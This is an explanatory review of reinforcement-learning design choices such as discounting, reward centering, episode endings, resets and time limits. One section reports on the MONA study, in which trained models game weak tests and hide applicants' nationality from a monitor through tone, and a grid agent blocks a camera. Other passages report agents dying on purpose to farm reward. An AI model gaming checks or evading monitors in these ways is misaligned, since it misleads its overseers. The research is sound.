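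Partial observability can also call for a longer horizon, since an agent may have to give up reward now to gather information it can use later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values reducing its own uncertainty. On two tasks that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.90, because neither looked far enough ahead for more observations to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, the agent that values information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task, in which an agent chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Most of this gap appeared between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. Both findings can be right, since a short horizon protects against a poor model but also removes the reason to gather information.

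An agent can also fail completely at the task while losing little return. Suppose the evaluation discount in the running example is 0.97 and the agent plans at 0.90. It will loop and never do the hard task, but at γ = 0.97 looping is worth only 4 percent less than finishing, so the agent is nearly optimal by Jiang and colleagues' measure.

Designers often have to use a γ below 1. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), an agent trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, failed when γ was above 0.99, even though the task had a limited length. *Reward Tweaking* learns a replacement reward that lets the agent plan over a short horizon and still maximise the original total reward. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. At lower discount factors, the replacement was harder to learn and results varied more between random seeds.

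### Average reward for unending tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues reject discounting as an objective for tasks that never end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can represent every possible policy, but a neural network of limited size can't represent them all. Among those it can represent, one policy may return 10 from state A and 0 from state B, while another returns 0 and 10, and this definition gives no way to choose between them.

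To compare policies, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each state. Weighting by the start states makes little sense in an unending task, because the agent may never see those states again. If the designer instead weights each state by the share of time the agent spends there, the discount factor does not affect how the policies rank. The weighted average of the discounted values, multiplied by 1−γ, equals the average reward at any γ. For example, the four positions in the running example's loop have values of 24.6, 24.9, 25.1 and 25.4 at γ = 0.99. Their mean is 25, and 25 × 0.01 is the average reward of 0.25.

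An agent can't use just any γ and still maximise average reward. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, which is why it can go left in the two-route example. Moving γ close enough to 1 solves this in principle, because the Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. But how close γ must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

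*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes much of the same argument but notes that raising γ works particularly well when action gaps are large. Over long horizons, these gaps can become tiny relative to the values. In the running example, delaying the loop by one step always reduces its value by a fraction 1−γ, which is 10 percent at γ = 0.90 but only 0.1 percent at γ = 0.999. A network whose estimates are off by 1 percent can easily miss the 0.1 percent difference.

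The argument is weaker for tasks that end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues accept that episodic tasks have natural start states and a natural objective, the sum of rewards per episode. Average reward is also useless for a one-off achievement, as the running example shows. Someone who holds Jiang and colleagues' view can accept average reward as the right measure of success and still discount during training.

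Some of the same researchers later took roughly that position. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep average reward as the goal and γ as a parameter of the algorithm, and make discounted methods work at values of γ close to 1. They use the fact that a state's discounted value has three parts:

value = (average reward)/(1−γ) + relative value + a small error

The first part is the same for every state, so it does not affect which action is best, but it becomes very large as γ approaches 1. In the paper's example, the agent cycles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three moves, so its average reward is 1 per move.

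| State | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Centred value at γ = 0.8 | Centred value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.15 | 101.01 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| B | 3.93 | 98.99 | −1.07 | −1.01 |
| C | 4.92 | 99.99 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

Reward centering removes the common part by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it. A plain running average is enough when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but it would be wrong for a different policy, so in that case the method adjusts the estimate using the errors in the agent's value predictions.

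Naik, Wan and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queue of jobs that the agent must accept or reject. Without centering, the learned values grew from about 27 at γ = 0.9 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and performance got worse at high discount factors. With centering, the values stayed below 1 and performance did not fall. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward substantially changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned but made little difference to the centered version. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several algorithms on simulated robots and found average improvements in reward per step of 8.5 to 158 percent.

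Centering is unsuitable for episodic tasks because it can change which behavior is best. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, making a slow route as good as a fast one. In the running example, subtracting the loop's average of 0.25 from every reward would make finishing better than looping at γ = 0.99, with a return of 8.4 compared with −0.4. The designer might welcome this result, but centering would produce it by changing the task, not by helping the agent learn it.

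### Learning with several horizons

The best γ for training also depends on how the rewards are laid out. Samiei and colleagues placed two clusters of 20 rewards, each worth 1, at opposite ends of a grid and trained agents with each of their ten discount factors. They scored the agents on total undiscounted reward, so γ affected training but not the scoring. The best γ was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the clusters were tight and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when the rewards were more spread out. Fewer rewards per cluster also favoured a larger γ.

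The differences between tasks were greater. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked best for reaching a single goal among lava cells. In a four-room task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. A γ tuned on the clusters would have been a poor choice for the other tasks.

Samiei and colleagues instead learn a separate set of values for each discount factor. A small gating network assigns each set a weight based on the current state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The network learns its weights by predicting the undiscounted return. In a sequence of three tasks, the agent's total reward stayed between 36 and 40 in every run, comparable to its reward with the best single discount factors.

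But the gating network did not reliably find the best discount factors. On the four-room task, it favoured worse ones in five runs, although the agent still collected the large reward in all of them. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each task and reset it, along with the exploration rate, whenever the task changed, so the agent did not have to detect the change on its own. All the experiments used small grids and a table of values instead of a neural network.

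### Short horizons against reward hacking

A short horizon can also be a safety measure, because an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to prepare ways to obtain them by cheating. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, applies this idea to multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to obtain an undeserved return.

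In MONA, each action is trained only on its own immediate reward, which amounts to γ = 0. Such an agent would normally be useless for long tasks, so an overseer adds an approval reward, a prediction of how much the action will help later on. The agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

Like an ideal potential, approval lets an agent choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, but the foresight comes from the overseer. In the running example, an agent one step away from the easy reward would take it unless the overseer's approval for a step of the hard task exceeded 1.

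Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured their correctness but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

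In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance dropped sharply, but the performance of the model trained with MONA was unaffected. The MONA model decided about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

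Two-step tasks reveal little about long horizons, which the researchers studied in a grid world. The agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. If the agent first uses one of the two blocks to obstruct the camera, it can push both in and score twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single block as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

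The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The hidden signals came back, because the model could still get more reward by influencing the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers.

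An agent trained with MONA is less capable because it won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, a move that experts at first took for a blunder. A designer can recover some of this ability by lengthening the horizon to a few steps, but that generally also gives the agent more room for multi-step hacking. For the systems of 2025, the researchers considered the loss of capability too great and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA mainly for future agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

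## Deciding what ends an episode

At γ = 0.99, the agent in the running example does better by looping because finishing the hard task ends the episode and stops any further reward. The designer chose to end the episode there, just as they chose the rewards of 1 and 20. Changing what ends the episode, or what the agent receives when it ends, can change the best policy even if every other reward stays the same.

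### Staying for rewards and leaving to avoid costs

Value after termination is zero, so the agent weighs the reward it could still earn by continuing against zero. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent does better by prolonging the episode. If every step gives a negative reward, it does better by ending the episode as soon as it can, unless ending it carries a large enough penalty.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, with no discounting. It can reach a goal at step 30 for a reward of 5, or leave through an exit at step 1 with a penalty of 10. Leaving gives −1 − 10 = −11, and reaching the goal gives −30 + 5 = −25. The best policy is to leave, although the designer rewarded the goal and penalised the exit.

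If R is the goal reward and P the exit penalty, the goal is better only when −30 + R > −1 − P, which means

R + P > 29

The 29 is the reward lost to the extra steps. A goal reward of 20 and the same penalty of 10 add up to 30, which is just enough. But if the goal is 60 steps away, the sum has to exceed 59, so a penalty that works on a small map may fail on a larger one.

### Adding a constant to every reward

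In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. In an episode of T steps, it adds c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), or cT without discounting. The constant therefore favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

In the exit example, the constant changes the return from leaving to −11 + c and the return from reaching the goal to −25 + 30c. The agent behaves as the designer wanted only if c is between 14/29 (about 0.48) and 1. If c is smaller, leaving gives the higher return. If c exceeds 1, every step gives a positive reward, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

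This is also why reward centering, which would subtract 0.25 from every reward, makes finishing the better policy in the running example. At γ = 0.99, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the return by 100 times that constant if the agent loops but only 26 times if it finishes, so subtracting 0.14 per step is enough to make finishing better.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. The paper defines death as the point when the environment stops sending observations and rewards. The agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state with zero reward forever, even though the designer never specified that reward. It therefore avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, and takes such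 an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative.

Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 thus turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because death's implicit reward stays at zero. The theorems cover only certain, immediate death and rewards of a single sign. Most designers mix positive and negative rewards, in which case the result depends on the numbers, as it does in the exit example. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself if it became too capable, but they add that such an agent would pose its own safety risk.

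An agent that has to learn about its environment within a single life can never observe its own death, so every risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. An agent that trains over many episodes doesn't have this problem, because its data includes the episodes in which it failed.

### Learned rewards with a built-in sign

A designer who learns the reward from data can introduce the same bias without choosing any numbers. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than from the agent, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1−D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that both leave the value after the end of an episode at zero.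 The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode under the first formula and to end it under the second, whatever the expert did.

Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal, and the expert goes straight from one to the next. With a fully trained classifier, the first formula gives the agent about 0.30 for moving to the middle, 0.48 for moving on to the goal, and close to 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, while going back once before reaching the goal has a return of 1.06. Going back and forth forever has a return of about 15.1, so the agent can get a higher return by never reaching the goal than by copying the expert.

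Longer demonstrations do not fix this. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider a classifier that gives every expert action the same reward and all other actions zero. Looping near the goal then earns a higher return than reaching it whenever γ is above about 0.62, however many steps the expert took.

The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, with a classifier that always output 0.5, so the agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored around 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and higher than the score of an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without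 Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, note that standing still in Hopper also scores around 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than to stay upright.

On tasks where the agent should finish quickly, the positive formula did badly. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm from 600 human demonstrations of tasks such as reaching a block, and it failed completely. Their remedy adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves. The classifier learns a reward for this state too, by comparing how the expert's episodes and the agent's episodes end. With a reward of r_a per step in the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

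last reward + γ·r_a/(1−γ)

In the three-state example, if r_a is 0.2, reaching the goal gains an extra 19.8 at γ = 0.99, which is more than the agent could earn by going back and forth forever. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues had the agent learn the absorbing state's value through repeated updates, because calculating it directly from the formula was much less stable. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the drawback that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment to add the new state.

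A single absorbing state also cannot distinguish between endings. Jena and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it has not opened the red one first, and DistShift ends when the agent touches either the goal or lava. In the other two tasks, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four versions of GAIL. The reward in the last column, log D − log(1−D), can be positive or negative.

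| Task | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned absorbing-state reward | Reward of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DoorKey | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GoToDoor | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| DistShift | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

The 26 percent in GoToDoor is about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. In Empty, agents trained with the negative reward succeeded every time, even with an untrained classifier, because a constant penalty per step is enough to make an agent go to the only exit.

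Jena and colleagues recommend the reward that can be positive or negative, but their argument for it assumes a classifier that already recognises every expert action. Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised the same formula because the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, which makes most early rewards negative and teaches the agent to end the episode. In these grids, the agent evidently recovered from any such phase. The evidence is fairly limited, since each percentage comes from 60 attempts by three trained agents, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm. The gap between 26 and 97 percent is still too large to dismiss, but the gap between 93 and 97 percent means little.

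*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates the bias with two tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should prolong the episode in EarlyTerm+ and end it early in EarlyTerm−. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. A biased implementation could therefore seem to have learned the task if it were tested on only one of them.

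The tests also exposed a flaw in a program that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. It compared clips of equal length and ignored that some led to the episode ending early. Since every state in a task gives the same reward, all the clips looked equally good and the program learned nothing from them. The agent kept its random initial reward, so its performance ranged from expert to random by luck.

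A designer who knows what the end of an episode means can choose the sign of the rewards deliberately. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for flying a simulated aircraft from comparisons between whole flights. These comparisons fit positive and negative rewards equally well. The researchers used negative rewards for the landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success. But an episode also ends if the aircraft passes the landing point high above the runway, so a negative sign alone would favour overshooting as much as landing. The rewards must still differ between states in a way that favours a proper approach.

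### Counting the next attempt

When an ordinary episode ends, the return stops accumulating and the environment resets. A designer can have one without the other.

| | The return stops | The return continues |
|---|---|---|
| The environment resets | An ordinary episode | A task that restarts, where the next round counts |
| The environment carries on | The loss of one life in a game with several | An endless task without resets |

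In ordinary training, a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, but its rewards do not count towards the previous episode's return because the learning algorithm does not bootstrap from the new start state. This makes sense when the designer will judge each attempt separately and when the next attempt starts the same way regardless of how the last one ended.

As a result, the agent may learn a policy that collects less reward over all of training. In the running example, an agent that keeps finishing the hard task collects a total reward of 2,000 in 3,000 steps, while one that loops collects 750. At γ = 0.99, the learning algorithm still favours looping, because it assigns each finish a value of 14.9 and counts no reward after it.

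Suppose instead that finishing restarts the task and the next round counts. The value V of finishing every round is then the value of one finish plus the discounted value of starting again:

V = 14.9 + 0.99³⁰·V

This gives V = 57.4, compared with 24.6 for looping. The rewards, discount factor and actions are unchanged, so the change at the boundary is enough to make finishing, rather than looping, the better choice. For finishing to be better, the hard task's reward now only has to exceed 8.6, rather than 33. Finishing would still be better if each restart took up to 62 steps without reward.

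With restarts, finishing is better at every γ above about 0.938, whereas with a single round it was better only between about 0.953 and 0.975. Finishing also has a higher average reward, 0.67 per step compared with 0.25. Since both policies now continue forever, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which one is better.

### Deliberate failure

If failure restarts the task and the agent's return includes reward from the next attempt, the agent can gain by failing. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known case in the Atari game Road Runner, where the player collects points while running from a coyote. Agents learn to die on purpose at a precise moment so that they replay part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

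Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck, so it is partly a learning failure. An agent that played Level 2 well would presumably have less reason to go back. But the exploit also depends on where the return ends. If it had ended when the agent lost a life, the agent would have gained nothing by dying, because the replayed points would not have counted.

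Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent deaths on Level 1 with a second network, trained on a human's decisions about which actions to block. An early version stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. This probably worked because the blocking network did not recognise a position so unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

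They also tried a penalty for dying that was larger than any return the agent could earn afterwards. This removed the incentive to die, but the agent still died occasionally. In Pong, where they investigated a similar failure, the agent completely stopped attempting the forbidden move only when they turned off both learning and random action choice. They concluded that the network was gradually forgetting the penalty and had to make the mistake again to relearn it. So a penalty large enough to make the best policy avoid a mistake may not stop the agent from making it during training.

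Farrahi and Mahmood found deliberate failure in Hopper. The standard reward is 1 for every step on which the robot does not fall, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large movements. An episode normally ends when the robot falls, but they treated the fall and reset as an ordinary transition between states, so rewards after the reset counted. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, with reward centering.

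In most runs, this agent had a higher average reward than the ordinary episodic agent, but it earned less than 1,000 between resets. Diving is faster than hopping, so the best strategy under the reward was to dive forward, fall, return to a standing position and dive again. In the episodic task, the reward of 1 per step had kept the robot upright, because a fall ended the episode and the robot lost all later rewards. Once the rewards continued after a fall, falling barely reduced the number of these per-step rewards the robot received.

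Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. The continuing agent then did as well as the episodic one when both were scored on the original reward. The same changes, with penalties of 50 to 100, worked for three other simulated robots. Performance also depended less on the discount factor, especially near γ = 1. The right size for the penalty depends on how often the robot can fall. If a dive takes 50 steps, for example, a penalty of 500 averages 10 per step.

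An agent can sometimes do better by failing more often. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* gave simulated robots a penalty of 10 for each reset and compared agents trained this way with agents trained on ordinary episodes. When both were scored on the continuing task, the continuing agents did better because they moved faster and accepted more falls. That is the right trade-off if a fall is only as bad as losing 10 units of reward. Raising the penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes increased the total reward, so the best penalty for training may be larger than the one that matches the actual harm of a fall.

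### Learning without resets

A designer can also remove resets. This is attractive for physical robots, because each reset takes time and often needs a person, but it makes learning much harder. *An Empirical Study* tested four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets. On three tasks, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs.

The study then added resets at random moments, testing three probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per step. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, SAC's improvement over random behaviour became almost fifteen times as large. On Pusher, where an arm moves an object to a target, resets made almost no difference. Each comparison used the best of the three probabilities, which slightly overstates the benefit of resets, but not by enough to explain the gain on Swimmer.

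Resets helped for two reasons. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the agent without resets stayed in a small set of poor positions for long periods, while random resets moved it out. In Swimmer, one of the robot's recorded angles drifted to −50 radians, so the agent kept encountering numbers it had never seen. Converting every angle to an equivalent one between −π and π made three of the four algorithms much better without any resets. A better description of the state may therefore provide part of the benefit of resets.

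Farrahi and Mahmood found a similar exploration problem in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. They first had to change the reward. The usual reward penalizes distance from the target, but in their continuing version a successful touch makes a new target appear somewhere else, which increases the distance. The arm could then earn the most by hovering near a target without touching it, so they replaced the penalty with a reward of 100 for each touch.

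With the new reward, the arm learned when its position was reset every 50 steps, but in most runs without these resets it failed to learn or learned much more slowly. It often stayed still or got stuck at a joint limit. The agent recovered the lost performance when its actions were made more random each time it stopped improving or got worse. This also worked on a real robot that used camera images.

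Some tasks require resets. The simulated Hopper, for example, cannot stand up after a fall, so without resets no algorithm could recover from its first mistake. If the agent can always get back to the start, it can instead learn a second policy that returns it there, and alternate between the two policies. Another option is to let the agent request a reset for a penalty, as a cleaning robot might when it is trapped in cables. In *An Empirical Study*, however, some agents that controlled their own resets did barely better than random policies, or worse, so current algorithms can't be relied on to choose their own resets well.

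### Choosing the endings and their rewards

The designer must decide what ends the return, what reward comes with each ending, and whether any later value should count. Success is a natural end for a one-off task. The reward for success has to exceed what the agent could collect by continuing the episode, or the steps before success have to carry a penalty. If the finished system will repeat the task, as a delivery robot does, the designer can include the next round's rewards in the return and account for the time needed to prepare for that round.

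Ending an episode on failure saves the training time an agent would spend in states from which it can't succeed. But if each step has a negative reward, failure needs a penalty, and that penalty can be too small or too large. Suppose the agent in the exit example has a 20 percent chance of crashing at step 15 on its way to the goal, and the penalty P applies to both the crash and the exit. The task ends after 100 steps at the latest. The three policies have the following expected returns.

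| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Leave at step 1 | −1 − P |
| Try to reach the goal | 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−15 − P) = −23 − 0.2P |
| Stand still until the end | −100 |

Trying is the best policy only if P lies between 27.5 and 385. The agent leaves at once if P is lower and stands still if P is higher.

A simple, workable penalty for failure is −1 for each step left in the episode. An agent that fails at step 15 then receives −85 for the remaining steps, so its total is −100, the same as if it had stood still. Leaving at step 1 also gives −100, while trying for the goal has an expected return of −40. This penalty is a hand-written equivalent of an absorbing state with a reward of −1 per step. It removes the reason to fail early but makes a crash no worse than standing still, so the designer should add a further penalty if a crash does damage.

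In games with several lives, the designer must also decide whether losing a life ends the episode. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues ended the agent's episode whenever it lost a life, but reset the game only when it was over. The agent then learns that it gets no further reward after losing a life, without having to replay the game from the beginning each time. But it treats losing its first life like losing its last, so it may avoid giving up a life even when that would earn more reward overall. Letting value carry over from one life to the next allows the agent to make such trades, but the designer then has to check whether dying also gives it a way to earn extra reward, such as another run through an easy level.

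## Handling time limits

Most training code stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has neither succeeded nor failed. Reaching this limit is a termination if the limit is part of the task and a truncation if it only makes training more convenient, and the designer has to handle the two differently.

### The running example with a deadline

Suppose the time limit is part of the task in the running example and rewards are not discounted. The table gives the total reward for three policies under two time limits.

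| Policy | 60 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loop until the limit | 15 | 25 |
| Start the hard task at once | 20 | 20 |
| Loop first, then finish the hard task | 27 (7 loops) | 37 (17 loops) |

With a 100-step limit, the agent loops 17 times, which takes 68 steps, and finishes the hard task at step 98. One more loop would leave only 28 steps, too few to finish. Looping for a while before finishing is now the best policy because the loop's rewards stop at the limit anyway. It was never the best policy without a limit. Under either limit, the agent gives up eight loops, worth a total reward of 8, to earn 20 for finishing.

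An agent that sees neither a clock nor its own history can't carry out this plan. Every completed loop returns it to a state that looks the same, so a deterministic policy either loops until the limit or starts the hard task immediately. Acting at random hardly helps. With 100 steps, the best random policy starts the hard task about one time in twenty and earns 25.8 on average, far less than 37.

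If the agent can see how many steps remain, it only needs to loop while at least 34 are left and then start the hard task. It earns 37 this way with a limit of 100 steps and 27 with a limit of 60. Counting loops would also work, but the agent would need a different count for each limit.

### Remaining time as an input

Pardo and colleagues describe the problem as state aliasing, where different states look identical to the agent. An environment with a limit of T steps is in effect T copies of itself, one for each number of steps remaining, and every action moves the agent to the copy with one fewer step remaining. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't tell these copies apart.

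This also interferes with learning. The agent usually bootstraps from the next state's estimated value, but not when the time limit ends the episode there. Its estimate of a state's value therefore settles at an average across different amounts of remaining time, which may be wrong for all of them.

The remedy for a limit that belongs to the task is time-awareness, which means giving the agent the remaining time as an input. If k steps remain before the action, the target for the old state's value is

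- r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit
- r + γ·V(s′, k−1), otherwise.

The smallest example in the paper is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the last step gives a return of 1, while jumping on the first gives −8. A time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump, but the best policy for an agent that cannot observe the time is never to jump.

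The Two-Goal problem shows how aliasing distorts value estimates. Reaching one corner of a grid gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives −1, and staying still gives 0. Episodes start in random cells and last at most three steps. For an agent that doesn't observe the time, the cell next to the 50 has a value of 49. In a cell two moves away, one update in three falls on the time limit, where the target is just −1, so at γ = 0.99 the value is −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31. The same calculation gives about 12 for a cell four moves away, even though no agent can reach the goal from there in three steps. The agent heads for the goal anyway and ends the episode with a total reward of −3. The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays where it is.

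Remaining time can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another of the paper's problems, the agent drives behind a queue of cars and earns 1 if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. With one slot to go and one step left, the agent should overtake, since 0.8 is higher than 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once. This assumes that a failed attempt without a crash leaves the car in place.

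Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. Including the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but the version without the remaining time later stopped improving. An agent that keeps falling over seldom reaches the time limit, so aliasing becomes a problem only as the agent gets better. At γ = 1, the rewards cut off by the limit are not discounted, and the version without the remaining time often failed completely.

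On Hopper, the one-legged robot from the previous section, the time-aware agent learned what the researchers call a "photo finish". Just before a 300-step limit, it threw itself forward to gain extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended before a fall could reduce its reward.

The agent without the time input did not learn this, and at γ = 1 it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. This looks like a learning failure, because hopping earns the same bonus plus a reward for speed. A large bonus can also cause this behaviour. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a simulated two-legged walker. The bonus of 1 worked best. With 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and with 0, it had too much difficulty learning to walk.

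### Bootstrapping at a training cut

The photo finish is the wrong behaviour for a robot that should keep moving indefinitely. The designer could remove the limit, but short episodes give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues therefore keep the limit and change the update, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The target is

- r, if the environment itself ends the episode
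- r + γ·V(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit.

In this case, the agent doesn't need to observe how much time remains before the episode is cut off, because the real task doesn't depend on it.

On the Two-Goal grid, each way of handling the same three-step limit produced a different policy.

| Handling of the limit | Learned policy |
|---|---|
| Counts as an ending, time not visible | Always go to the nearest goal |
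| Counts as an ending, time visible | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay |
| Bootstrap at the limit | Always go to the goal worth 50 |

Without a time limit, the best policy is to go to the goal worth 50. The agent learned this policy even though no episode lasted longer than three steps, because the goal's value spread from cell to cell through the value estimates.

The effect on Hopper was much larger. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, an agent with partial-episode bootstrapping could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. The method also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO in the paper's detailed comparison, which used training episodes of 300 steps, and on a task in which a ball has to push a cube to one target after another, with 50 steps per training episode and 1,000 per test.

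Reda and colleagues later found significant improvements with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others. This pattern is expected if the incorrect updates at the limit cause the damage.

The incorrect updates that come from treating a time limit as a true termination do more harm when an algorithm reuses old data. How often the agent is in a given state when time runs out depends on its policy, so stored experience becomes misleading as the policy changes. In a grid world with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that storing more experience made learning much worse. When the agent bootstrapped at the limit, the amount stored made almost no difference.

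The method relies on the agent's value estimate for the state where the time limit cuts off the episode. If the agent has never explored beyond that point, the estimate may be useless, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states.

Bootstrapping correctly at a time limit does not fix a flawed reward, and treating the limit as a true ending can hide the flaw. In the running example at γ = 0.99, suppose the designer cuts training episodes at 60 steps. If the cut counts as an ending, looping returns about 11 from the start, less than the 14.9 for finishing, so the agent may well learn to finish. With bootstrapping, looping is again worth 24.6, so the apparent success came from counting the cut as an ending rather than from the reward of 20.

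### Termination and truncation in code

Older versions of Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, reported the end of an episode with a single flag called "done". A typical update was

target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × V(next state)

This drops the value of the next state after every ending, including a training cut. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an explanation from the organisation that maintains the library, most users did not know about the distinction because the documentation had left it out, and a large amount of tutorial code was wrong as a result. Since version 0.26, the environment has returned separate flags for termination and truncation, and the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corrected line:

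target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

The error is still easy to make. A training loop has to reset the environment after either kind of ending, so programmers often combine the two flags into one. The combined flag is correct for deciding when to reset, but using it in the update repeats the error.

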